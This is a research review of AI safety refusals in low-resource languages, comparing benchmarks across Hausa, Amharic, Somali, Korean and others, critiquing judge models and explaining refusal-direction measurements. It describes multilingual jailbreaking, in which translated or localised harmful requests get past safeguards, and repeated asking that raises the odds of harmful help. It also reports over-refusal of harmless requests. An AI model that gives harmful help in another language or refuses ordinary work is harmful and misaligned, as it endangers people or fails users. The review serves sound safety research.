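The lower figure comes from *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark for four West African languages. In January 2026, Faruna gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper commercial models, 14 harmful requests per language. The requests covered physical harm, poisons, violence against particular targets, and harm presented as history or culture. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

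Faruna also proposed a measure of how much refusal a model loses when the language changes, called Refusal Centroid Drift:

refusal lost = 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English)

For Hausa this gives 1 − 40/90, or 0.56, meaning that 56% of the refusals seen in English are lost in Hausa. A proportion helps in comparing models, because a gap of 50 points is worse in a model that refuses 60% of requests in English than in one that refuses all of them. However, the values printed in the paper are plain differences, such as 0.50 for Hausa and 0.55 for Igala, where the formula gives 0.61. The measure's name is also misleading, because "centroid" refers to a model's internal states and the measure uses only its answers.

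The design has more serious problems. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages were placed in a local cultural setting, so the study cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of wording. A program detected refusals mainly by looking for English phrases such as an apology or "unable to provide", so it could count a polite refusal from Gemini in Hausa as compliance. It also tended to count answers of fewer than 20 words as refusals, whatever their content. With 14 requests, a single answer changes the refusal rate by seven percentage points, more than the difference between Hausa and Igala.

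For each of the four languages, the paper describes one harmful answer to a request that did not get a harmful answer in English. Some of the failures were therefore real, but the paper is weak evidence of how common they were.

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful requests in Hausa to Qwen 2.5 7B, the same model that refused 25% in Somali. A version of Gemini judged 100% of the answers safe. But Gemini also rated the language of these apparent refusals, marking 96.2% as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality. When the researchers read some of the answers themselves, they found that the model often had not engaged with the request.

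Qwen may have behaved much the same way in Somali and Hausa, although one paper reports a refusal rate of 25% in Somali and another reports 100% in Hausa. In the Hausa study, Lemofouet and colleagues used a judge with only two labels for safety, and the Somali answers would have scored 96% by the same method. They concluded that the 100% rate came from Qwen's poor Hausa and not from safety training. On 200 harmless Hausa requests, Qwen scored 26% for helpfulness, with a partly helpful answer counting as half.

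### Amharic, and Hausa again

The most useful numbers for Amharic come from Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, a benchmark in seven African languages published in June 2026. They used two main kinds of request:

- 100 requests from an English benchmark, which native speakers corrected after machine translation without changing the Western setting.
- 343 requests that people in Nigeria wrote about harms in Africa, and that native speakers then translated and adapted to their own region.

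The researchers had first removed from the second set any requests that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 easily refused. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers as refused, harmful or deflected. The deflected label is close to unclear output, but it also includes evasive answers.

The table gives results for GPT-4o, from 2024, and for two open models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek 3.2. Each cell shows the percentages refused, harmful and deflected, in that order. The best commercial models generally refused more often.

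| Model | Requests | English | Amharic | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translated | 95 / 3 / 2 | 69 / 22 / 9 | 85 / 8 / 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Translated | 92 / 7 / 1 | 76 / 18 / 6 | 84 / 9 / 7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Translated | 100 / 0 / 0 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 75 / 14 / 11 |
| GPT-4o | Localised | 68 / 24 / 8 | 38 / 18 / 44 | 59 / 26 / 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Localised | 72 / 23 / 4 | 46 / 20 / 34 | 61 / 20 / 19 |
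| DeepSeek 3.2 | Localised | 71 / 22 / 7 | 41 / 18 / 40 | 62 / 15 / 23 |

The models gave harmful help in about one in five answers to the requests translated into Amharic, compared with almost none in English. These models are much larger than the ones in the Somali test and handle Amharic well enough to give harmful help.

With the localised requests, the three models refused much less often in Amharic than in English, but they also gave harmful help slightly less often. Deflections rose instead, to between 34% and 44%. Perhaps the local names and institutions made the requests harder for the models to interpret. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 26 to 30 points lower in Amharic than in English with either set of requests, but it gave more harmful answers in Amharic only with the translated set.

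These results rely on GPT-4.1 to tell refusals from deflections, which it often failed to do in Amharic. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label five models' answers to 50 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of the speakers on 80% of answers in Swahili, about 70% in Hausa and only 57% in Amharic. Two newer judge models agreed with the majority on 60% and 63% of the Amharic answers.

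The native speakers' own labels, averaged over the five models, were as follows:

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Hausa | 43% | 48% | 10% |

The models refused harmful requests much more often in Hausa than in Amharic, but they also gave unsafe answers much more often in Hausa. Both differences seem to have arisen because the models understood Hausa better. A safety team mainly concerned with attackers getting help would therefore focus on the wrong languages if it ranked them by refusal rate alone.

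The speakers also found far fewer refusals than the judge model, GPT-4.1, usually did. They counted a 6% refusal rate for GPT-4o in Amharic, while the rate based on GPT-4.1's judgments was at least 35% on each of the benchmark's main sets. The 50 requests may have been harder than average, or GPT-4.1 may often mistake confused Amharic answers for refusals. If GPT-4.1 is making that mistake, the Amharic refusal rates in the larger table are too high.

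The human figures don't include a refusal gap because nobody labelled English answers in the same way. For 36 of the 250 Amharic answers, the three speakers chose three different labels. According to the paper, the analysis leaves out such ties, but each model's percentages only make sense if they include all 50 answers, so the ties are apparently counted somewhere. The Amharic shares could therefore be off by up to 14 points.

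Akinode and colleagues also tried 100 harmless requests that resemble the translated harmful ones. The three models in the larger table refused 44 to 48% of them in Hausa, much as in English (45 to 48%), and 26 to 41% in Amharic. These rates are surprisingly high, which may be partly because the judge's published instructions describe the user's request as harmful. The models also gave deflections, or answers that missed the point, to 11 to 13% of the harmless requests in English and 26 to 47% in Amharic. For ordinary Amharic speakers, deflections were at least as much of a problem as refusals.

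### Scores across ten African languages

Azime and colleagues used the AFRIGUARD requests to test how chat models answer, as well as to test filters. In the chat model part of the study, published in October 2026, they gave ten models the requests in English and in all ten African languages, including Oromo. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for risk handling, cultural understanding and language quality. Human reviewers of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba answers accepted at least 87% of the judge's labels, but they could see those labels while reviewing, which makes agreement more likely.

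Under the judge's instructions, an answer that was harmless only because it was incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language did not count as safe and was labelled "incidental non-assistance". Under this rule, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 for safety in English and 32 in the African languages, and its language score fell from 74 to 8. The much larger Gemma 4 31B scored 88 for safety in English and 69 in the African languages. The best commercial model's safety score in the African languages came within about two points of its English score.

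These scores are not refusal rates, because half of the requests were harmless and a model also lost points for refusing those or answering them badly. The scores are averages over ten languages, so they don't show whether results differed between Amharic and Oromo.

Azime and colleagues charted refusals by language, using two automatic detectors. The older one was not trained for African languages and could process only the first 512 tokens of text. It found few refusals of harmful requests in most of the ten languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the exceptions. Their own detector, trained on AFRIGUARD, found more refusals in the same answers. The keyword method used for Hausa in January 2026 is cruder than either detector.

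### Burmese and the other missing languages

No published refusal rates turned up for Burmese, Tigrinya, Pashto, Dari or Rohingya. Some may be in the appendix of a large multilingual study, and AI companies may have measured others without publishing them. For Oromo, the AFRIGUARD charts seem to be the only source.

For Burmese, the closest match is *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures. It tests guard models, so it shows whether a filter would flag a request but not whether a chatbot would refuse it. One of its examples also shows how hard it would be to agree on a Burmese test. The example asks for a blog post arguing that it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism, and the annotators marked it as obviously harmful. Many people elsewhere would call that ordinary free speech, and in Myanmar, where Buddhist nationalists led the campaign against the Rohingya,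 refusing the request would mean taking a side.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) covers Amharic and Hausa, but it measures models' internal states rather than their answers, so it does not show how often they refuse harmful requests.

Results in one language allow only rough guesses about related languages. Models probably give more confused answers in Tigrinya than in Amharic, because less text is available in Tigrinya. It is impossible to predict whether they also give more harmful help, because poor language skills can reduce both refusals and harmful answers. A test in Iranian Persian would be a rough guide to Dari, but it would miss Afghan slurs and place names.

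### Results by language

The dates below are those of publication. Rates from different rows are not comparable unless the study and the method are the same.

| Language | Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | Dahir, May 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Aya 23 8B | Refused 5 to 60% (English 83 to 100%); harmful 4 to 12%; unclear 30 to 91% |
| Hausa | Faruna, March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Refused about 40% (English about 90%); 14 requests, keyword detection |
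| Hausa | Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Refused 100%, but 96% of these answers were low quality |
| Hausa | Akinode and colleagues, June 2026, judge model | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek 3.2 | Refused 75 to 85% of translated and 59 to 62% of localised requests |
| Hausa | Akinode and colleagues, June 2026, native speakers | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek 3.2 | Refused 43%; harmful 48%; deflected 10% |
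| Amharic | Akinode and colleagues, June 2026, judge model | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek 3.2 | Refused 69 to 76% of translated and 38 to 46% of localised requests |
| Amharic | Akinode and colleagues, June 2026, native speakers | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek 3.2 | Refused 15%; harmful 22%; deflected 63% |
| Yoruba, Igbo, Igala | Faruna, March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Refused about 55%, 50% and 35% |
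| Oromo | Azime and colleagues, October 2026 | Ten models | Safety scores pooled with nine other languages; refusals charted with two automatic detectors |
| Ukrainian, standard Arabic | Yong and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 (superseded) | Refused 96% and 94% |
| Burmese | None found | – | Guard models only, in *SEA-SafeguardBench* |
| Tigrinya | None found | – | – |
| Pashto, Dari | None found | – | – |
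| Rohingya | None found | – | – |

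## Have the newest models closed the gap with English?

On the best-known multilingual safety test, leading commercial models now give harmful answers about as often in Swahili as in Chinese. But that test covers only three low-resource languages, each with at least tens of millions of speakers. In a much wider test published in October 2026, translation still turned many safe answers into unsafe ones.

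### The 2023 test, repeated

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MultiJail test, which consists of 315 harmful requests, each in English and nine other languages. According to Mustafa and Wu, requests in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) drew harmful answers in 2023 at about three times the rate of requests in the high-resource languages.

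Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, repeated the test on 13 models and collected 81,900 answers, an average of two per model for each request. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource languages. If the two groups were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24).

That p-value is surprisingly high for so much data. Each low-resource language accounts for a tenth of the answers, so the three together account for about 24,600. If the test had counted every answer as a separate observation, a difference of 2.3 points would be far too large to attribute to chance. The test therefore probably treated each model as one observation, and 13 models that differ a lot are too few to establish a small average gap. The result is compatible with no gap or with a gap of several points.

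The gap differed a lot between models. It was about zero for Claude and GPT, 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024 that refused only 7% of harmful requests in Somali. Assuming all 13 models answered equally often, the average gap for the 12 models other than Llama was about one point.

This is good evidence that the best commercial models have improved since 2023 in these three languages. But the requests and their translations have been public for three years, so developers may have trained their models on them. A small gap also doesn't mean the models are safe, since more than one answer in five here was unsafe even in the high-resource languages.

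Llama 3.1 8B also did worse outside English in a smaller test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Because the test had only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as 5%, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

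### Commercial and open models in Korean

Lee and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, built a test to separate the effect of language from that of local setting. Native speakers translated 1,235 harmful requests into Korean. Where a request mentioned American places or institutions, they also wrote a version with Korean ones, in both English and Korean. The requests were elaborate, and their writers had refined them by trying them on leading American models. A panel of three judge models then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how much dangerous detail it contained.

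On requests with no local references, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English (lower is safer). The average drop was about 10 points. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered the score by another 4 points on average.

To test whether elaborate wording explained the lower compliance in Korean, the researchers reduced each request to one or two plain sentences. The five commercial models from American companies still complied an average of 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, but the five open models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often in Korean. The open models had therefore seemed safer in Korean because the elaborate prompts were less effective after translation.

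The commercial models did better partly because they refused more requests of all kinds. Some models refused harmless requests up to twice as often in Korean as in English.

Korean also has plenty of available text and a large technology industry behind it, so these results are a poor guide to Burmese or Tigrinya. The difference between commercial and open models probably applies better to those languages, since commercial developers tend to spend more on safety training.

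### Models that are least safe in English

At Stanford University, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on a larger scale for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 61 configurations of commercial models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. A configuration is one model with one setting for how random its answers are. Each configuration answered every request ten times, for a total of 1.9 million answers.

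Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, the unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

The count of 22 overstates how common the pattern is, because the 16 Grok configurations are probably four models at four settings each, and the DeepSeek ones appear to be a single model. DeepSeek's reversal also has little practical importance because its unsafe rates were so low, at about 3% overall. Most of the GPT models did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from earlier research.

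Grok was still 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in the low-resource languages after the researchers corrected for failures to understand the requests. Small models often fail this way in Somali, and such failures could have made Grok look safer in Bengali, but only 2.2% of its answers showed signs of them. The researchers have no proven explanation for the remaining gap, though Grok's refusals in English are weak, which leaves plenty of room for other languages to look better.

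The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second test, XSafety. The total matches the first test's by coincidence, because eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal and eight GPT ones now did. Which models are least safe in English therefore depends partly on the requests.

### A formula for separating the causes

An unsafe rate mixes up several things: a weak model, a hard request, a difficult language and a bad translation. Zhang and colleagues separated them with item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the model is the pupil, and a safe answer counts as correct:

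P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the probability is 50%. The other terms are as follows:

- θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely.
- δ adjusts θ for one language. It is negative if the model is weaker there than in English.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
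- γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all models and requests.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular request in one particular language.
- α is how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

Take an invented request with α = 1 and β = 1, and a language X with γ = 0.4. Model A is strong in English (θ = 4) but slightly weaker in X (δ = −0.3). Model B is weak in English (θ = 2) but does better in X (δ = 0.8). If the request has no special difficulty in X, then τ = 0. If it does, say because the model recognises a weapon by its English name but not by its name in X, τ might be 1.5. For model A, the second case works out as:

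P(safe) = σ((4 − 0.3) − (1 + 0.4 + 1.5)) = σ(0.8) = 69%

| Probability of a safe answer | English | X, with τ = 0 | X, with τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 91% | 69% |
| Model B | 73% | 80% | 48% |

Like Grok, model B is least safe in English on the ordinary request, but it is less safe than model A in every column, so someone who looked only at the gap with English would prefer the worse model. The table also shows that an average can hide one badly affected request. If only one request in 20 had a τ of 1.5, model A's average in X would still be about 90%. With α = 2 instead of 1, model A's probability of answering the difficult request safely would rise from 69% to 83%, because α multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty.

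The data alone cannot fully separate γ from τ, because a language that is difficult in general looks the same as one in which every request happens to be difficult. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests that behaved similarly in all languages, held their τ close to zero, and assumed that most other values of τ are small. The split between the two terms depends on these choices.

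The requests with large τ tended to involve theft, property crime and weapons, while τ was smaller for subjects like discrimination. Large values of τ were also most common in the languages with the least text. In Javanese, 44% of the requests outside the 40 were harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. A developer checking whether a model is safe for use in a war would benefit from looking at weapons requests separately.

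### Ten models in 79 languages

The best evidence that the gap with English is still open comes from *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), which tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Depending on the model, 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests it handled safely in English got an unsafe answer when translated.

The measure, which Migone calls the bypass rate, leaves out requests that were already unsafe in English:

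bypass rate = safe in English but unsafe in translation / safe in English

This keeps a model's general weakness from being mistaken for a language problem. However, the measure counts only the requests that got worse answers in translation and ignores those that got better ones, so it can be high even when there is no gap. In the invented example below, a model answers 100 requests once in English and once in another language, and 20% of its answers are unsafe in each language.

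| | Unsafe in translation | Safe in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The bypass rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%, although the model is equally safe in both languages. Random variation between answers alone could produce this table. The bypass rate still fairly measures what an attacker gains by trying a second language, but it overstates the disadvantage of people who speak that language.

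Random variation is unlikely to explain the whole result. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study, with ten models, 78 low-resource languages and more than 210,000 answers. It also reports the simple difference in unsafe rates between English and the other languages. The rate was 20 to 25 percentage points higher outside English for the worst-affected models, about 15 points higher for a second group, and 6 to 9 points higher for a third. The gap was less than 6 points for the remaining models because they were unsafe in every language.

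Welo Data also reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If 20% of answers in a low-resource Indo-European language were unsafe, the rate in the other two families would be 29 to 32%. Dinka, Nuer, Fur and Masalit are usually classed as Nilo-Saharan, and Lingala, Mooré and Igbo are Niger-Congo. Welo Data gives no figure for Afro-Asiatic, the family of Amharic, Somali and Hausa, or for Sino-Tibetan, which includes Burmese.

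Bad translation may explain much of this ranking of families. Migone concedes that the languages with the highest bypass rates also tended to have degenerate translations, so the ranking cannot show whether the safeguards or the translations were at fault. The finding that models differ in which languages they have trouble with held up in every statistical check. Translation quality alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since all ten models received the same translations.

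Migone also found that the ranking of the ten models was unstable. Migone conditioned on English safety in three reasonable ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, even though their answers stayed the same. A company or aid organisation should therefore not choose between these models by their bypass rates.

Migone has a commercial interest in the subject. A document from the technology conference Web Summit (2026) identifies Migone as vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells language data and multilingual testing. The company's account of the study ends by inviting readers to have their own models evaluated. But the paper is more careful than the marketing, and it reports problems with translation and ranking that the company would have little reason to advertise. Scale AI also sells data and evaluation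 services, so the same caution applies to some of the evidence on the other side.

The ten models may also be rather old. They probably predate 2026, since CIO Dive (2025) carried a press release announcing the results in November 2025.

### Why the results disagree

The choice of languages explains much of this. Bengali is Indo-European and Javanese is Austronesian, and Welo Data found smaller gaps in both families. Only Swahili belongs to one of the two families with the worst results, and it is among the best-resourced languages in Africa.

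Several comparisons suggest that Swahili is a poor stand-in for languages with less text. Oppong and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 often switched language or misread the request in Hausa and in Twi, a language of Ghana, but was more stable in Swahili. Akinode and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, their judge model, agreed with native speakers far more often in Swahili than in Amharic. A closed gap on MultiJail is therefore weak evidence about safety in Amharic, and weaker still for Tigrinya or Burmese.

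Evidence from Nigeria supports the same conclusion. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes a test of six models on 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the models refused less often and gave more harmful answers in the two Nigerian languages. In Yoruba, many of the remaining safe responses were safe because the model failed to engage with the request. In Pidgin, the harm that models most often failed to block was cultural stereotyping, a serious weakness in a country where ethnic and religious stereotypes contribute to violence.

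In the AFRIGUARD test, the best commercial model was on average almost as safe in ten African languages (including Amharic, Oromo and Hausa) as in English. This makes it plausible that the best models have closed most of the gap in the larger African languages.

Results for open models vary more. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports tests in up to 60 languages. On one standard set of harmful requests, the unsafe rate of Olmo, an American research model, rose from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation. Two versions of Apertus, a Swiss public model, also did worse in nearly every other language than in English, while Llama was least safe in English. For three models, localised prompts led to fewer harmful answers than translated ones in most languages, although people often assume localised prompts are more dangerous. For the smaller Apertus, they led to more harmful answers in all eight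 languages shown.

In the same tests, low unsafe rates sometimes came with frequent refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless requests paired with harmful ones. Such over-refusal is avoidable, since a few models were safe without it, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on one set of requests.

### Errors from translation

Every study that translates English requests contains translation errors, which can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A model may misread a garbled request and give a useless answer, which counts as safe. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu became roughly 30% more common when human translators replaced software. But a mistranslation can also make a dangerous request harmless, and a judge that relies on the original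 wording may then mark a helpful answer as unsafe.

MultiJail contains mistakes of this second kind, although it was presented as the work of native translators. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 of its translations. The speakers found 40 to be poor or unintelligible and noted problems in another 66, or 11% altogether. One translation turned an expression for starting a car without its key into one for warming the car up. The researchers also used a language model to rate the original English requests, and it classed 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless.

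These errors do not overturn the MultiJail results. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though the few severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme values. When *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* kept only requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, no language's unsafe rate changed by more than 2.4 points. However, all these checks used languages with fairly good translation software. Translation errors would probably matter far more in Dinka or Tigrinya, where few people are available to find them.

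Even accurate translations can be poor test prompts. Zhang and colleagues gave native speakers 30 accurate translations with extreme values of τ. In 12 of them, the speakers found a concept foreign to their culture or wording that sounded less threatening than in English. Some mentioned American agencies or identity numbers, which would be strange in a request from someone in Myanmar.

### Errors from single runs

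A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened more in low-resource languages than in English. Studies of these languages, which are also the least researched, therefore need to repeat each request more times, but they often run it only once.

The researchers simulated a set of models whose answers depended on a single underlying quality to see how much repetition was needed. With one answer per request, they could trace only 24% of the variation to that quality. The share rose to 73% with ten answers and passed 85% with 30. One answer per request can still give a decent estimate of an average over hundreds of requests, but it is a weak basis for judging which requests are dangerous or which of two similar models is safer.

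Repetition also matters because a malicious user can ask again. If a model gives harmful help in 10% of its answers to a request, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting harmful help at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

### Errors from judge models

Most of these studies rely on a judge model that may handle the language poorly. Researchers sometimes translate the answers into English before judging them, which adds another source of error. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested how much this affected the labels on 163 Igbo answers. The two sets of labels agreed on only 72.4% of the answers, with 47% marked harmful in one set and 57% in the other. That ten-point difference is more than four times the gap Lee and colleagues measured between low-resource and high-resource languages.

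Judge models that work well in English can be much worse elsewhere. Lee and colleagues tested 2,024 possible panels of three judge models against human labels. The panel that did best on the English requests had an F1 score of 88 there, but only 75 on the Korean versions with Korean settings. They chose a panel that was slightly worse in English but more consistent across the four versions.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether answers were safe, and it agreed with human reviewers in 93 to 97% of cases. This is reassuring for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, where native speakers reviewed the answers. For Swahili and Javanese, the reviewers read the answers through Google Translate, so they would have missed anything the translation hid.

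### What developers and governments test

In a joint exercise led by Singapore, AI safety institutes and other government bodies translated more than 6,000 requests into ten languages and tested safeguards against five kinds of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, summarises the results in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to get round them, especially outside English. Models used to judge the responses disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has an enormous amount of text, so plenty of data does not guarantee a reliable judge.

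The ten languages included Farsi, whose results are a rough guide to Dari, and Swahili, but not Burmese, Amharic, Somali, Hausa or Pashto. Kenya's participation shows that coverage can grow when a government with its own institute proposes its language and supplies speakers. Myanmar, Somalia and Sudan cannot do this, so coverage of their languages will depend on outsiders or on neighbours who share them.

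The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Developers have good reason to put these first, because one successful attack could kill many people and an attacker can use any language. But a model could pass every test on these topics in Amharic and still write a persuasive call to attack a neighbouring village. The brief recognises that local idioms, institutions and laws can change or obscure what counts as harmful. Translating an English list of weapons questions would not reveal those problems.

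Companies usually report their own safety tests in a system card, a document published with each new model. A card helps answer this question only if it names the languages tested and gives results for each one. An average over 20 languages can be high even if the model does very badly in one of them. Scores for general knowledge in a language do not show whether the model refuses harmful requests in that language.

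Lee et al. and Zhang et al. tested models that have since been replaced, and Migone probably did too. No refusal rates were found for the current leading models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, in Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya, Somali, Hausa or Pashto. These models may well be safer in these languages than their predecessors, but they are probably also more fluent, so their remaining failures could do more harm.

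## Why does refusal learned in English fail in some languages?

Language models give more harmful answers and more irrelevant ones in low-resource languages. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) reported both problems in *The Language Barrier*, an early test of GPT-4. They machine-translated harmful English requests and sorted the answers into harmful, harmless (a refusal) and irrelevant. In nine high-resource languages, nearly all answers were relevant, and at most 2% of the relevant ones were harmful. In Hausa, only 76% of answers were relevant and 32% of those were harmful, so about 24% of all answers were harmful (0.32 × 0.76). People often quote the paper's summary figure of 35% harmful in low-resource languages, but the rates in its table average 30%.

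Researchers have proposed four explanations, and more than one can be true of the same model:

- The model does not understand the request.
- The model understands the request, but the meaning does not set off a refusal.
- Safety training gave the model no usable signal in that language.
- People express the harm in local terms that safety training never covered.

### Does the model understand the request?

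*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tests comprehension directly by asking models to summarise, in English, the goal of each harmful request. A model that reads a language better than it writes it could therefore still do well. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English, but only 10.0 to 48.4% when they were in four lower-resource languages. The other models identified 60.1 to 94.7% in those languages.

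Small models, then, often fail to interpret the user's request correctly. This can explain missing refusals, but it doesn't explain harmful help well, because a model has to interpret a request at least roughly correctly to help with it. In the same study, the small models' average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the lower-resource languages. In Somali, small models similarly lost most of their refusals and produced mainly unclear output. The harmful answers that larger models gave in Hausa and Amharic need another explanation.

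### How to calculate a refusal direction

To find out whether a model registers harm without refusing, researchers look at its internal states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer it represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, and researchers can record that list at the end of a prompt. They then calculate the refusal direction in English and compare it with another language:

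1. Record the model's state at one layer for many harmful English prompts, and average the lists.
2. Do the same for harmless English prompts.
3. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, r_en, is the refusal direction.
4. Repeat all this in another language to get r_x. The subtraction removes whatever harmful and harmless prompts in that language have in common, such as the script.
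5. Project r_x onto r_en to see how much of the English difference remains.

The last step gives a percentage called the retained component:

retained component = (r_en · r_x) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. At 100%, harmful prompts shift the model along the English direction as far as they do in English. At 0%, they do not shift it along that direction, and a negative value means they shift it the opposite way.

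The percentage leaves out any difference between harmful and harmless prompts that lies outside the English direction. In an invented model whose state has only two numbers, the average English state is (1, 2) for harmless prompts and (5, 2) for harmful ones, so r_en is (4, 0). In language X the averages are (2, 6) and (3, 9), so r_x is (1, 3). The retained component is (4 × 1 + 0 × 3) / (4 × 4 + 0 × 0), or 25%. Yet the two averages are 3.2 apart in X, not much less than the 4 in English. The model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in X, but mostly through the second number, which plays no part in the English direction.

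### Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi

Oppong and colleagues made this calculation for four African languages in August 2026. Their dataset, LoDNA, builds on an English collection of questions that a model should decline to answer. Native speakers corrected literal machine translations of these questions, then wrote a localised version of each. The main comparison covered three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

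For the literal prompts at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the two most different results were:

Swahili: 4.73 / 17.32 = 27%

Amharic: −1.16 / 15.56 = −7%

Harmful Swahili prompts moved Llama about a quarter as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts did. Harmful Amharic prompts moved it slightly backwards. The table gives the retained component as a percentage, first for literal prompts and then for localised ones.

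| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4 / −7.6 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −1.6 / −3.7 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | 27.3 / 27.7 | −7.4 / −7.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 5.8 / 4.9 | 3.7 / 2.4 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Every value is below 10% except the one for Swahili in Llama. Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training barely carries over to these languages inside the models.

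That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Weak comprehension could also produce a small projection, and the projection doesn't measure whether a model refuses. If a model understands little Amharic, the differences between its states for harmful and harmless prompts will have little to do with harm. Oppong and colleagues say that splitting Amharic words into many tokens probably distorted their measurements. They also only observed the models' states. To show that the missing component causes the missing refusals, they would have had to change the states and see whether the answers changed.

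The harmless prompts are another weakness. The English prompts came from one collection, the Hausa and Swahili prompts from a second, the Amharic prompts from a third, and the Twi prompts from a fourth, made up of translated sentence pairs. The subtraction therefore picks up differences in subject and format between the collections as well as differences in harm, and the percentages don't show how much each contributed.

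The team roughly checked the models' behaviour by calculating how likely each one was to begin with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. The average probability was about 1%. However, this check misses refusals worded differently, and native speakers who read the answers noted that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, the only case with a sizeable retained component.

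### A direction that many languages share

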